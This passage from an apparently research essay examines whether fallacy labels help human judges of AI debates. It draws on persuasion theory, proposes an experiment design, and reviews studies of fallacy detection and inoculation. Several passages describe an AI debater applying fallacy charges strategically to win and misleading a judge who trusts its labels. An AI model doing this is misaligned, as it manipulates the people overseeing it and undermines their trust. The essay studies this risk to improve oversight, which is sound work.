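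Suppose that 30 of every 100 arguments are fallacious. A careful critic puts a fallacy label on 80% of the fallacious arguments and 10% of the good ones, which makes 24 correct labels and 7 false ones. An argument with this critic's label therefore has a 77% chance (24/31) of being fallacious, up from 30% before the label. A second critic labels 90% of the fallacious arguments and 60% of the good ones. It catches more fallacies, but it makes 27 correct labels and 42 false ones, so its label raises the probability only to 39%. If a critic labels fallacious and good arguments at the same rate, the probability stays at 30%, even if the critic sounds confident.

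The absence of a label from the eager critic is useful information. The critic leaves only 31 arguments unlabeled, and 3 of them are fallacious, so the absence of a label lowers the probability that an argument is fallacious from 30% to about 10%.

Measured error rates for a fallacy detector can replace some of these invented ones. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) tested a classifier trained on CoCoLoFa, a collection of comments on news articles. It wrongly flagged 16.6% of the collection's non-fallacious comments. They then used a language model to write good arguments with the same pattern of reasoning as a fallacy, such as an appeal to a climatologist about the climate, and the classifier flagged 58.9% of those. Assuming the classifier also catches 80% of fallacies, a flag would raise the probability that an argument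 is fallacious from 30% to 67% at the lower error rate, but only to 37% at the higher one. The official should use the higher rate, because model A's argument cites an expert, whether or not the citation is any good.

These calculations treat the critic's error rates as fixed, but a debater that wants to win can choose when to make a charge. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs the investigation but must report its result honestly. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. The prosecutor's best design incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while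 knowing that only 30% are guilty.

The judge in this example is perfectly rational and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but still gains nothing from it. Following the evidence gives the right verdict 70% of the time (40% correct acquittals plus 30% correct convictions), and so would always acquitting. A critic in the prosecutor's position would apply the fallacy label to every fallacious argument and to 43% of good ones. An official who doesn't know the critic's policy could do even worse than the judge, by trusting the labels as if they came from a careful critic.

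Changing the critic's incentives would change how informative its charges are. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes a prompt stating that the critic loses if it disputes a solution that the judge finds correct. This discourages indiscriminate charges, but only if the judge can recognize the false ones, because the critic isn't penalized for a false charge that convinces the judge.

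The official's ability to tell correct charges from false ones therefore needs measuring too. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses one parameter for how well people distinguish correct from incorrect AI advice and another for how readily they accept it in general. In that model, accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) also proposes signal detection theory as a framework for people who have to catch inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

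### An experiment on labels in debates

Liu and colleagues' study of manipulative rhetoric comes close to the experiment needed. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, and applied each manipulation sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. This let them separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of arguing for the truth. In one manipulation a debater committed fallacies, but none varied whether an opponent named a fallacy, so the study can't be used to measure the effect of a label.

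An experiment on labels could keep that structure and vary the argument and the reply. In the bridge debate, model A would cite an engineer who had inspected the bridge and done the calculations, or one who had never examined it. The transcript should include these facts, because otherwise the official could only guess whether the charge was correct. Model B would then give one of four replies:

| Reply | Engineer never examined the bridge | Engineer inspected the bridge |
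|---|---|---|
| No charge | "The city should decide with care." | "The city should decide with care." |
| Bare label | "That is an appeal to authority." | "That is an appeal to authority." |
| Explained charge | "That is an appeal to authority: she has never examined this bridge." | "That is an appeal to authority: her opinion is not a load test." |
| Explanation without the name | "She has never examined this bridge." | "Her opinion is not a load test." |

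Comparing the bare label with no charge shows the name's effect by itself. Comparing the explained charge with the explanation alone shows what the name adds to an explanation. Without the second comparison, researchers could mistake the effect of a good explanation for the effect of the label. When model B challenges the good argument, its explanation should be true but too weak to defeat the argument, because an invented fact would make the experiment a test of lying.

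The explanation should be in the transcript itself. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) gave 18 people a browser extension that highlighted fallacies in online posts. Few of them looked at the explanations, partly because they had already seen the fallacies in a demonstration, and they took the highlights as general signs of a problem. If the official had to click to see an explanation, many "explained charges" would in practice be bare labels.

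The good arguments also have to resemble fallacies. Singh and colleagues had two annotators check 183 supposedly non-fallacious items from four collections. The annotators found only three good arguments that used the same pattern of reasoning as one of the fallacies under study. A judge can accept off-topic remarks and plain opinions without having to decide whether a particular appeal to an expert is fair, which is much harder. An experiment that took its good arguments from those collections would probably underestimate the harm from false charges of fallacy.

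Each kind of argument should appear on the side of the correct answer half the time. Even a good argument can support a false answer, as when a careful inspection misses a hidden crack. If every fallacious argument in the experiment defended a false answer, a judge could get a perfect score on those debates by always committing the argument from fallacy, which means rejecting a conclusion because an argument for it is fallacious. The truthful side should also speak first in half the debates, because Liu and colleagues' judges were right 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

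If model B attaches fallacy labels to good and fallacious arguments equally often, its labels have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a judge who knew this would give them no weight as testimony. Any rise in d′ would have to come from the label prompting the judge to read the argument more closely. If a separate set of judges instead had a critic that labeled 80% of fallacious arguments and 10% of good ones, they could achieve a d′ of 2.12 by accepting its labels without reading the arguments. Judges who did this would do badly once the critic began applying labels only to win. To find out whether judges are reading more closely or deferring to the critic, experimenters must vary the critic's reliability and look separately at the cases where its label is false.

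### Three outcomes

Judges should answer three questions: how well the argument supports its conclusion, how probable the conclusion is, and which side wins.

When model B correctly shows that the engineer's approval is worthless, the official should rate the argument much lower, but the official's belief that the bridge is safe should only fall back to its level before the argument. An experiment that recorded only ratings would miss an official whose belief fell below that level, which would be the argument from fallacy, and would count the label as a success. The experimenter therefore has to ask the official how likely the bridge is to be safe before the argument, after it, and after model B's charge of fallacy.

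The verdict may not follow from either of the other answers. An official could accept the charge, think the bridge probably unsafe, and still vote for model A because it argued better overall. The verdict matters most for debate as an oversight method, since training would reward winning it, but researchers can't tell from the verdict alone where a judge went wrong.

Asking judges about an argument before they give a verdict could make them more careful. Liu and colleagues avoided this by asking about bias only after people had voted. Those who correctly identified the manipulated side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This might mean that noticing manipulation protects people from it, or that people who had already rejected a side were more likely to call it manipulative. Asking some judges the questions before the vote and others afterwards would help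 separate the two explanations.

### How many judges

Suppose a label changes the share of judges who reach the correct verdict from 50% to 60%. Experimenters commonly want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With the usual 5% significance threshold, and one verdict per judge, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

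where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. For 0.5 and 0.6 this gives 385 people per group. A ready-made table, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, puts the number at 389, and at only 95 for a change from 50% to 70%. A change from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 people per group.

That is enough to compare two replies to one kind of argument. To show that a label affects fallacious arguments differently from good ones, the experimenter has to compare two changes, each with its own sampling error. If labels raised rejection of fallacious arguments from 50% to 60% and left rejection of good arguments at 50%, detecting the difference would take about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,000 in all.

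Liu and colleagues tested four kinds of manipulation on 369 judges, and planned for 80 judges to see each kind. They estimated that fallacies moved verdicts 7.1 percentage points toward the side that used them. The 95% confidence interval ran from −3.9 to 18.0, so the result is compatible with both a large effect and no effect.

A study needs fewer participants if each person makes many judgements. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people each rate 16 fallacious and 16 non-fallacious comments, with labels attributing them to a human, an AI or a mixture of both. For a given article, some participants saw a fallacious comment and others saw a non-fallacious one, so the topic could not explain the difference in ratings. The critical test compared how much the source label changed ratings of each kind. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 out of 5 for logical accuracy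 when labelled as human-written and 2.40 with no label, while ratings of non-fallacious comments barely changed. Averaging over both kinds would have obscured this difference.

Whole debates take much longer to read than comments, so few judges could get through 32 of them. A judge who sees many charges in a row may also learn how far to trust the critic, and judge the last debate differently from the first. But more judges can't make up for too few debates. Nahar and colleagues' analysis allowed for differences between comments as well as between people, because an effect that depends on a few unusual items may not appear with others. Liu and colleagues used four detective stories, and if thousands more people judged the same four, we still wouldn't know whether the effect holds for a fifth.

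## How well people spot fallacies, with and without training

A fallacy label adds little if readers have already noticed the fault, so how much it could help depends on what they notice unaided. Teaching readers about fallacies is an alternative to having a critic label each argument. Readers are good at spotting blatant fallacies but worse at spotting disguised ones. Short lessons improve their ability to name a fallacy more than their judgement about what to believe.

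### Blatant and disguised fallacies

In the "Conceptions of Reasonableness" project, Frans van Eemeren, Bart Garssen and Bert Meuffels ran a series of experiments to test whether ordinary people share the standards of pragma-dialectics, the theory that defines a fallacy as a breach of the rules of discussion. Their book on the experiments, *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness*, was published in 2009. According to *For your own good* (2026), people consistently judged clear violations of the rules to be unreasonable.

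If people are this good at recognising fallacies, it is puzzling that so many go unnoticed in real discussions. *For your own good* tests one explanation, using *argumentum ad baculum*, a fallacy in which a speaker uses a threat to stop someone from putting forward a view or doubting one. A contractor who tells the official in charge of the bridge, "Approve it or I'll have you fired," is making an obvious threat. The contractor could apply the same pressure but make it sound like friendly advice by saying, "Officials who hold up projects like this don't last long, and I'd hate to see that happen to you."

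An earlier experiment in the Netherlands found that people were more likely to judge a threat reasonable if they could also read it as advice, and the 2026 replication in China found the same. These results suggest that people have most trouble with a fallacy when it resembles a legitimate move, which is also when a critic is most likely to wrongly allege one. The readers were not necessarily wrong, since some remarks of this kind really are advice.

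Fallacies are easier to spot in textbook examples. In a Finnish laboratory experiment, 58 volunteers judged 120 short arguments as strong or weak. Halfway through, the researchers told 30 of them to trust their first impressions and the other 28 to reason as carefully as they could. The first group answered faster, and the second seemed to slow down. But the two instructions did not differ significantly in their effect on how well people told strong arguments from weak ones, or on their bias toward either answer. Error rates were very low from the start, which left little room for careful thought to help.

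The researchers also tracked participants' mouse movements. When people gave a wrong answer, the cursor tended to drift toward the right one first, so they may have had some sense that the argument was weak but accepted it anyway. If so, a label might sometimes help by giving readers the confidence to act on a doubt they already have, though the experiment did not test this.

The low error rates partly reflect which arguments the researchers counted. Three experts rated every argument, and the main analysis left out any that at least one expert found hard to assess or that the experts placed on opposite sides of the scale. This removed 10 of the 63 arguments written as fallacies, but 28 of the 57 written as good arguments. One of the 28 argued for keeping cannabis illegal because most health experts consider it harmful. It is apparently hard to write a short argument that all experts will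 accept as good. The official judging the bridge debate has to assess arguments like these and can't leave out the difficult ones.

### Emotional wording added by a model

A language model can make a fallacy harder to recognise by rewording it. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites, 40 each of hasty generalisation, ad hominem, appeal to popularity, false cause and circular reasoning. They then asked four models to rewrite the arguments to provoke an emotion such as fear, anger or enjoyment without changing the reasoning. The models sometimes added a personal story or a vivid image, and sometimes replaced neutral words with loaded ones. For example, one rewrite added a sentence about the joy of watching ferrets dart around the room to an argument that they must make wonderful pets because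 more people are keeping them.

Three people read each of the resulting 1,000 arguments and chose one of the five fallacies or "none". All were native English speakers who had completed some higher education. Chen and colleagues scored their answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many examples of a fallacy people found with how often they were right when they named it. The average score fell from 0.56 for the original arguments to about 0.48 for the rewritten ones, a relative drop of 14.5%. The share of arguments that people considered fallacious fell from about 91% to 86%.

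With three of the four models, loaded words made it hardest for people to spot fallacies. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because loaded words spread through the argument itself, while a story or an image leaves the original argument intact beside the new material. Consistent with this, people spotted fallacies better when the rewriting had added more words.

The effect on persuasion was much smaller. Readers found the rewritten arguments 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals, and they gave most arguments the lowest possible rating. So people can fail to identify a fallacy and still not be persuaded by it. Measuring only whether readers chose the right name would overstate how much the models misled them.

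There are two reasons for caution about the drop in detection from 91% to 86%. First, in a preliminary check of eight models, the rewriting preserved the original fallacious reasoning in 89% of cases. Chen and colleagues chose the better models and dropped the technique that most often disrupted the reasoning, but some readers may still have seen an argument whose fault had changed. One rewrite, for example, replaced "don't like" with "hate", which changes the speaker's claim. Second, the experiment included no good arguments, so the drop may only reflect a change in response bias.

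Readers' F1 score also varied with the emotion they reported. It was 0.53 with enjoyment, 0.44 with no emotion, 0.34 with sadness and 0.28 with fear. Chen and colleagues could not assign these emotions, since readers often felt something other than what the model had aimed for, or nothing at all. The arguments that frightened people may therefore have been harder to judge for other reasons. Fear is justified if the house is burning, as Chen and colleagues point out, so not every emotional argument is suspect.

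### Who the reader thinks wrote it

Readers also judge the same fallacy differently depending on who they believe wrote it. Nahar and colleagues tested this with news comments. After a brief introduction to logical fallacies, each participant saw one of four source labels on every comment, or no label. People had written all the comments with help from AI, so most of the labels were untrue.

| Source label | Logical accuracy of fallacious comments (1 to 5) | Trust in the commenter (1 to 5) |
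|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |

Non-fallacious comments averaged 3.84 and received similar ratings under every label. The gap between them and fallacious comments was therefore about 1.4 points without a label, 1.3 with the AI label, and only 0.5 with the human one. The interaction between label and fallacy had a partial eta squared of 0.44, meaning it accounted for 44% of the variation left after setting aside the other effects in the analysis. This is a very large effect, since researchers conventionally call 0.14 large.

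Labels naming a human as the main author made people lenient toward fallacies. The AI label left ratings close to those of people who saw no label, and it did not lead people to mark down good comments. The two groups that saw human-author labels finished in about 25 minutes on average, compared with 28 minutes for the other groups, which Nahar and colleagues interpret as a sign that they examined the comments less closely. The human-label groups were no less confident in their ratings than people who saw the AI labels.

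In a debate between AI models, the judge usually knows that neither debater is human, so the AI row of the table is the most relevant. It provides some evidence that people don't dismiss good reasoning merely because a machine produced it. The leniency could return if someone copies a model's argument into a report under their own name. Participants took the label "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by AI, and they were as lenient toward comments with that label as toward those labelled purely human.

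The experiment is probably weaker evidence about good arguments that look like fallacies, because its comments came from the CoCoLoFa collection, and such arguments are rare in collections of this kind. People may readily accept an ordinary comment regardless of who wrote it, but still be suspicious of an AI system that cites an expert.

Nahar and colleagues also had three AI models rate the comments, and the source labels made little difference to the models' ratings. People and models had trouble with different fallacies. People gave relatively high ratings to hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while the models rated appeals to nature and tradition more leniently.

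### A half-hour lesson

Teaching people to recognise fallacies is an old idea, but few experiments have tested whether it also helps them decide what to believe. Hruschka and Appel, in *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news* (2023), compared two lessons of about 30 minutes, using 116 German undergraduates. Half of them read about five fallacies:

- straw man
- complex question, which smuggles an assumption into a question
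- begging the question
- false cause
- slippery slope

The lesson used Walton's approach, so each fallacy came with an explained example and two or three questions for deciding whether an argument really contains it. The other half of the students read about fake news, including how to recognise it and why people create it.

Before the fallacy lesson, its 58 students read five fallacious arguments and ticked the ones they considered fallacious. Only three students ticked all five. About a week after the lessons, both groups took a test containing 12 fallacious arguments. They had to say whether each argument was fallacious, and then name or explain the fault. The fallacy group did much better, with a Cohen's d of 1.07. (Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, not d′, the measure of discrimination.) If scores follow a normal curve, about 86% of the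 fallacy group scored above the other group's average.

This shows that people can learn the material and remember it for a week. It is weaker evidence that they became better judges of arguments. The test included only three good arguments, as fillers, and students earned points only for fallacies. A student who answered "fallacious" every time would have got full marks on the first part. The explanations are better evidence, since being suspicious of every argument doesn't help a student explain what is wrong with a circular one. However, the researcher who graded them had also supervised the lessons.

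The students then rated the accuracy of six real and six fake news stories. The fallacy group was no better than the fake-news group at telling them apart, contrary to Hruschka and Appel's prediction. The fallacy group scored 0.16 and the fake-news group scored 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no discernment and 1 means perfect discernment. The difference was not statistically significant.

Students who had learned about fake news rated all the stories, including the real ones, as slightly less accurate than students who had learned about fallacies did. The average ratings, rescaled to a maximum of 1, were 0.54 and 0.58 respectively. Hruschka and Appel suggest that teaching fallacies may avoid making people more sceptical of the news in general. But every group had a lesson, so the experiment can't show whether the fake-news lesson increased scepticism or the fallacy lesson reduced it, or whether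 either lesson improved discernment.

Hruschka and Appel also report an indirect benefit. The lesson raised scores on the fallacy test, and students who scored higher on that test were better at telling real news from fake (a correlation of 0.37). Their statistical model combines these results into a positive effect of the lesson on news discernment, but some unmeasured benefit of the fake-news lesson offset it. The correlation might arise because students who reason well or read carefully do well at both tasks, in which case raising someone's fallacy score would not necessarily make them better at judging news.

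### Ninety-second videos

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tried much shorter training. Psychological inoculation, named after vaccination, warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a harmless example and explains the trick. The researchers made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique. Two of the techniques, false dichotomies and ad hominem attacks, are standard fallacies. The others were incoherent arguments, scapegoating and emotionally manipulative language.

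More than 1,000 Americans took part in the test of each video. Half watched it, and the other half watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts, each shown at random in either a manipulative version or a neutral one of similar content and length. The table gives Cohen's d for how much better the first group distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones than the second did on three questions: whether the post used the technique, whether it was trustworthy, and whether they would share it.

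| Technique | Recognising it | Trustworthiness | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Ad hominem | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Every video helped people recognise its technique. The effects on trust were about a third to a half as large. The scapegoating video had no significant effect on trust or sharing, and the incoherence video had no significant effect on sharing. Some of the improvement in recognition may come from learning vocabulary, since people who have just heard what an ad hominem is have an advantage when asked whether a post contains one. Trust and sharing are better measures of whether the videos changed how people respond to an argument.

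A repeat of the emotional-language test a year later found somewhat larger effects (0.67 for recognition, 0.44 for trust and 0.34 for sharing). Asking people whether a post is manipulative might have made them trust it less, but varying the order of the questions in the repeat made no significant difference.

Roozenbeek and colleagues then showed two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within 24 hours, some viewers answered one question about which technique a headline used, as did similar users who had not seen the advertisement. One headline claimed that caffeine either keeps you awake for four hours or has no effect at all. Across 22,632 answers, recognition improved by about 5% on average. The effect size (Cohen's h) was 0.09, just below the 0.10 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. They still considered the result useful because each view cost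 only about five cents. All six headlines contained a manipulation technique, so the improvement may partly reflect response bias.

The emotional-language video might teach judges of AI arguments to distrust strong language, which isn't always manipulative. Roozenbeek and colleagues had to check separately whether their posts captured the manipulative kind. This distrust might make judges less vulnerable to the rewriting that Chen and colleagues tested, but it might also make them doubt a model's accurate but alarmingly worded report that a bridge is about to collapse.

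### How long it lasts and how far it carries

Most studies of inoculation measure its effect immediately, including 35 of the 42 studies (42,530 participants) in the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*. Thirty-one of the 42 reported how credible people found misinformation, but only 12 reported how well people told it from credible information. The evidence is therefore thinnest on what matters most for a trained judge, who might use the training weeks later and will have to tell good arguments from bad ones.

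Hruschka and Appel tested their students a week after the lesson, and the results are encouraging about how well people remember the training, although the students answered four revision questions on the lesson just before the test. Roozenbeek and colleagues could not tell how long the effect of their advertisements lasted beyond a day.

Whether training on one kind of problem transfers to another is also uncertain. The posts in the video experiments covered topics that the videos had not mentioned, so people can apply a technique to new subject matter. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, tested people on misinformation that had spread on social media and found that a 15-minute game gave players some resistance to it. However, the participants had come to the game's website on their own and may have been more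 interested in the subject than most people.

It is a bigger step to assume that learning about one technique protects people against another. Roozenbeek and colleagues could not test in the video experiments, for example, whether learning about false dichotomies protects people against scapegoating. They mention one encouraging case, in which inoculation videos made people more resistant to both Islamist and Islamophobic content. But these are different messages, and resisting both might require noticing the same techniques. A model could mislead a trained judge by using a fallacy that the training left out.

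### The dispute over distrust

The main objection to this kind of training is that it may only teach people to reject more. The argument began with *Bad News*, an online game in which players pose as fake news producers and try to gain followers without losing credibility, using techniques such as discrediting opponents, stirring up emotions and inventing conspiracies. *Go Viral!* is a similar but shorter game about COVID-19. In early studies, players trusted fake headlines less after playing, and researchers took this as evidence that the games work.

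Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five of these studies, using the area under the ROC curve to measure discrimination (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). They measured response bias separately, on an index from −1 (extremely ready to answer "true") to 1 (extremely ready to answer "false"). Several of the studies had a control group that played *Tetris* or did nothing. These are some of the results before and after the game:

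| Study and group | People | Discrimination | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, first online test, players | 13,564 | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 experiment, players | 96 | 0.73 to 0.75 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 experiment, controls | 102 | 0.70 to 0.71 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 2021 experiment, players | 58 | 0.88 to 0.88 | −0.16 to 0.14 |
| *Bad News*, 2021 experiment, controls | 60 | 0.87 to 0.86 | −0.21 to −0.14 |
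| *Go Viral!*, 2021 experiment, players | 151 | 0.86 to 0.89 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 experiment, controls | 235 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.08 to 0.11 |

In all of these studies, players became more inclined to answer "false", and by more than the controls did. Their ability to tell true from false barely changed in the 2020 and 2021 tests of *Bad News*. It improved among *Go Viral!* players, but nearly as much among the controls, who may have benefited from having taken the test before. The first online test had no control group. It also paired fake headlines invented by the researchers with true ones so well known that many participants would already have been sure of them.

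The choice of headlines can affect the result in other ways, so it is risky to draw conclusions about a game from a few headlines. In one of the reanalysed experiments, players who rated one set became clearly more distrustful (from 0.21 to 0.36 on the index), while those who rated another set hardly changed (from 0.14 to 0.17).

A study in India seemed to be the best evidence that *Bad News* improves discrimination, with an effect of 0.45. But all 1,002 participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so they might have improved because the later headlines were easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) ran a similar test on 150 Indian participants, but swapped the two sets for about half of them. Discrimination did not improve significantly (an effect of 0.04). Participants did not become significantly more distrustful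 either, so this result doesn't support the critics' worry about bias. However, each test contained only two true headlines, so it was a rather coarse measure of how people treat true news.

Defenders of inoculation replied with the larger reanalysis by Simchon and colleagues, which found that inoculation improved discrimination without adding bias. It pooled 33 experiments (37,025 participants in total) in a hierarchical model, which estimates each experiment's result and the overall average together.

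Both reanalyses use signal detection theory, so their disagreement must come from the evidence and how the researchers combined it. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham analyzed only the two games, mostly one experiment at a time, and often with fewer than 100 players. Experiments of that size would usually miss a small improvement. Simchon and colleagues had far more data and included videos as well as games. A video that explains one technique may also affect people differently from a game about how easily anyone can spread lies.

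The improvement may well be small. In the 14 experiments on *Bad News* that Seabrooke and colleagues list, the statistically significant gains in discrimination range from 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, leaving aside the Indian study. An effect of that size could easily show up among 37,025 people and be missed in Seabrooke and colleagues' own sample of 150, which they recruited to detect an effect of 0.30. Both sides could then be partly right. Inoculation may help slightly on average, and some versions may also make people more distrustful.

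Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds the larger reanalysis impressive but not decisive, because all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as misinformation that was unrealistically easy to recognise, more experiments like them would not remove it. He cites Hoes and colleagues, who collected their own data and found more scepticism without better discrimination. Their experiments tested fact-checking and media literacy tips, though, so they don't directly test the games and videos. The critics' best evidence on *Bad News* is not fully independent either, since two of the three researchers who ran the Indian retest also wrote the original critique. But Seabrooke and colleagues cite another experiment, by Graham and colleagues with 353 Canadian undergraduates, in which the game increased bias and did not significantly change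 discrimination.

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found a more modest benefit from inoculation. Its exploratory analysis compared true and false statements, some supporting climate action and some favouring delay. An inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false statements that favoured delay, with an effect of 0.11, but made no meaningful difference to how they judged the other three kinds.

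None of this settles whether teaching people about fallacies leads them to make more false charges. Telling true headlines from false ones is a different task from telling good arguments from fallacies. The neutral posts in the video experiments did not use the technique at all, so the experiments did not test whether people could recognise a fair attack on a speaker's credibility after learning about ad hominem. Boudry recalls students who saw fallacies everywhere, which is one reason to worry that training might lead to false charges.

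Feedback might reduce the problem. In an experiment by Leder and colleagues with 2,558 participants (included in Seabrooke and colleagues' list), some people only played *Bad News* while others also did exercises with feedback. Only the group with feedback became better at telling true news from fake, and only slightly (an effect of 0.06). Both groups became more distrustful, but the shift was smaller with feedback (0.16) than without it (0.35). Someone training judges of AI arguments could similarly give them good arguments that resemble fallacies and tell them each time they reject one.

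## What happens when a speaker names the other side's fallacy

Lessons warn people about fallacies they may meet later, whereas in a debate, a speaker who wants to win accuses the other side of a fallacy right after it makes its argument. Experiments on public arguments about science show that accusations made this way can persuade an audience. But the accuser in those experiments was right, so an audience that believed every accusation would have judged correctly.

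### A science denier on the radio

In *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, Schmid and Betsch (2019) report six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Participants heard or read a radio discussion with a science denier, someone who rejects well-established findings and argues against acting on them. He opposed vaccination against an invented disease called dysomeria in five experiments and action on climate change in the other.

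The denier made two arguments. Some participants got no reply to them. Others got a reply from an advocate for science, who did one of three things:

- gave facts about the subject, such as how closely laboratories monitor the vaccine (a *topic rebuttal*);
- exposed the denier's rhetorical technique (a *technique rebuttal*);
- did both.

Participants reported their attitude to vaccination or climate action, and their intention to act, before and after the discussion.

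The techniques resemble textbook fallacies. For example, "selectivity" means cherry-picking evidence, and "fake experts" is similar to a faulty appeal to authority. In the vaccination experiments, the denier said that nobody should have to take a vaccine until it is 100% safe. The advocate called this an "impossible expectation" and explained that science cannot guarantee complete safety for any medical product, even aspirin. In the climate experiment, the denier argued that animals can adapt to warming because squirrels in the Yukon were breeding earlier in the year. The advocate called this cherry-picking and pointed out that the denier had mentioned only one species in one region.

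The audience heard both the name of the fallacy and a reason for the charge, and could compare that reason with what the denier had just said. The results don't show what effect the name or the reason would have had alone.

The discussions lowered attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations and intentions by 0.21 (measured as Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as Cohen's d). Technique rebuttals reduced the denier's influence by 0.31 on both measures. Topic rebuttals did about as well, reducing it by 0.21 for attitudes and 0.33 for intentions. Advocates who used both did not do clearly better than those who used one. Their estimated advantage was 0.14 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions, and both confidence intervals included zero.

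Those figures for each kind of rebuttal average over people who also heard the other kind and people who did not. The table separates the two groups and shows the effect of each addition, with 95% confidence intervals.

| What the advocate added | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Technique rebuttal, without the facts | 0.37 (0.16 to 0.59) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.57) |
| Technique rebuttal, on top of the facts | 0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37) | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) |
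| Facts, without the technique rebuttal | 0.24 (−0.08 to 0.56) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.64) |
| Facts, on top of the technique rebuttal | 0.09 (−0.12 to 0.30) | 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.23) |

Exposing the technique clearly helped when the alternative was silence. It added little once the advocate had given the facts, at least for intentions, where the difference between the first two rows is statistically significant. Some of the benefit in the first row may also come simply from hearing somebody disagree with the denier. No group heard an advocate who replied without saying anything of substance, so the experiments cannot rule this out. (This is why, in the bridge experiment proposed earlier, model B says something bland when it makes no charge.)

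### What else the advocate said

The technique rebuttals also contained more than the charge. In the first two experiments, the advocate added that the disease was far riskier than the vaccine, which is a fact about the topic. Schmid and Betsch noticed the overlap, and in the third experiment they replaced that sentence with one saying that the denier's claims were untenable.

In that experiment, the technique rebuttal had no significant effect on attitudes (0.16) or intentions (0.11). Participants who heard only that rebuttal also rated the advocate's character more negatively than those who heard the others. Schmid and Betsch suspected that the new sentence sounded too disparaging, so in the next experiment they ended every rebuttal by recommending the vaccine. This version was the closest to a pure charge and did worst of the five vaccination experiments, though with 201 participants the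 weak result could easily be chance.

It is also unclear how the charges worked. If they persuaded people by exposing a fault, people should have rated the denier's arguments as weaker after hearing the charges. Three of the experiments measured this, in slightly different ways. Ratings of the denier fell a little each time, but never significantly. In the climate experiment, people instead rated the *advocate's* arguments as stronger. These experiments were small (112, 164 and 148 people), so they may have missed a real drop. But it is also possible that a charge changes what people believe about vaccination without changing what they think of the argument it attacks. That would be a problem for a judge of AI debates, because a fallacy charge is about the argument and should influence the judge through their assessment of it.

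Schmid and Betsch also checked for backfire, in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to weaken, and found no sign of it. In the American samples, technique rebuttals most helped the people the denier influenced most. Compared with no reply, these rebuttals improved attitudes by about 15 points out of 100 among conservatives and 5 among liberals. This analysis was exploratory, and the pattern disappeared when the German samples were included.

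In most of the experiments, a good reply reduced the drop in support for vaccination or climate action but did not eliminate it. How long the benefit lasts is unknown. The third experiment included a follow-up after a week, but Schmid and Betsch did not analyse it because the people who dropped out differed between conditions in ways that would have distorted the comparison.

### Corrections on social media

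Naming the technique works better on some subjects than on others. Vraga, Kim and Cook (2019), in *Testing Logic-based and Humor-based Corrections for Science, Health, and Political Misinformation*, tested humorous corrections and *logic-based corrections*, which explain the fallacy or misleading technique in a piece of misinformation. They used misinformation about climate change, gun control and vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV). Both kinds of correction reduced false beliefs about HPV vaccination, but neither reduced false beliefs about climate change or gun control.

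A later experiment compared factual and logic-based corrections. In the Cranky Uncle post *Which counters misinformation better*, co-author John Cook describes how he, Vraga and two colleagues showed people an Instagram post with a common climate myth, that emitting carbon dioxide is good because it is plant food. One group saw only the myth. Four others also saw a factual or logic-based correction, either before or after the myth. The factual correction explained that plants also need a suitable temperature and a steady supply of water. The logic-based correction explained the fallacy of oversimplification, with a cartoon that applied the myth's reasoning to eating ice cream.

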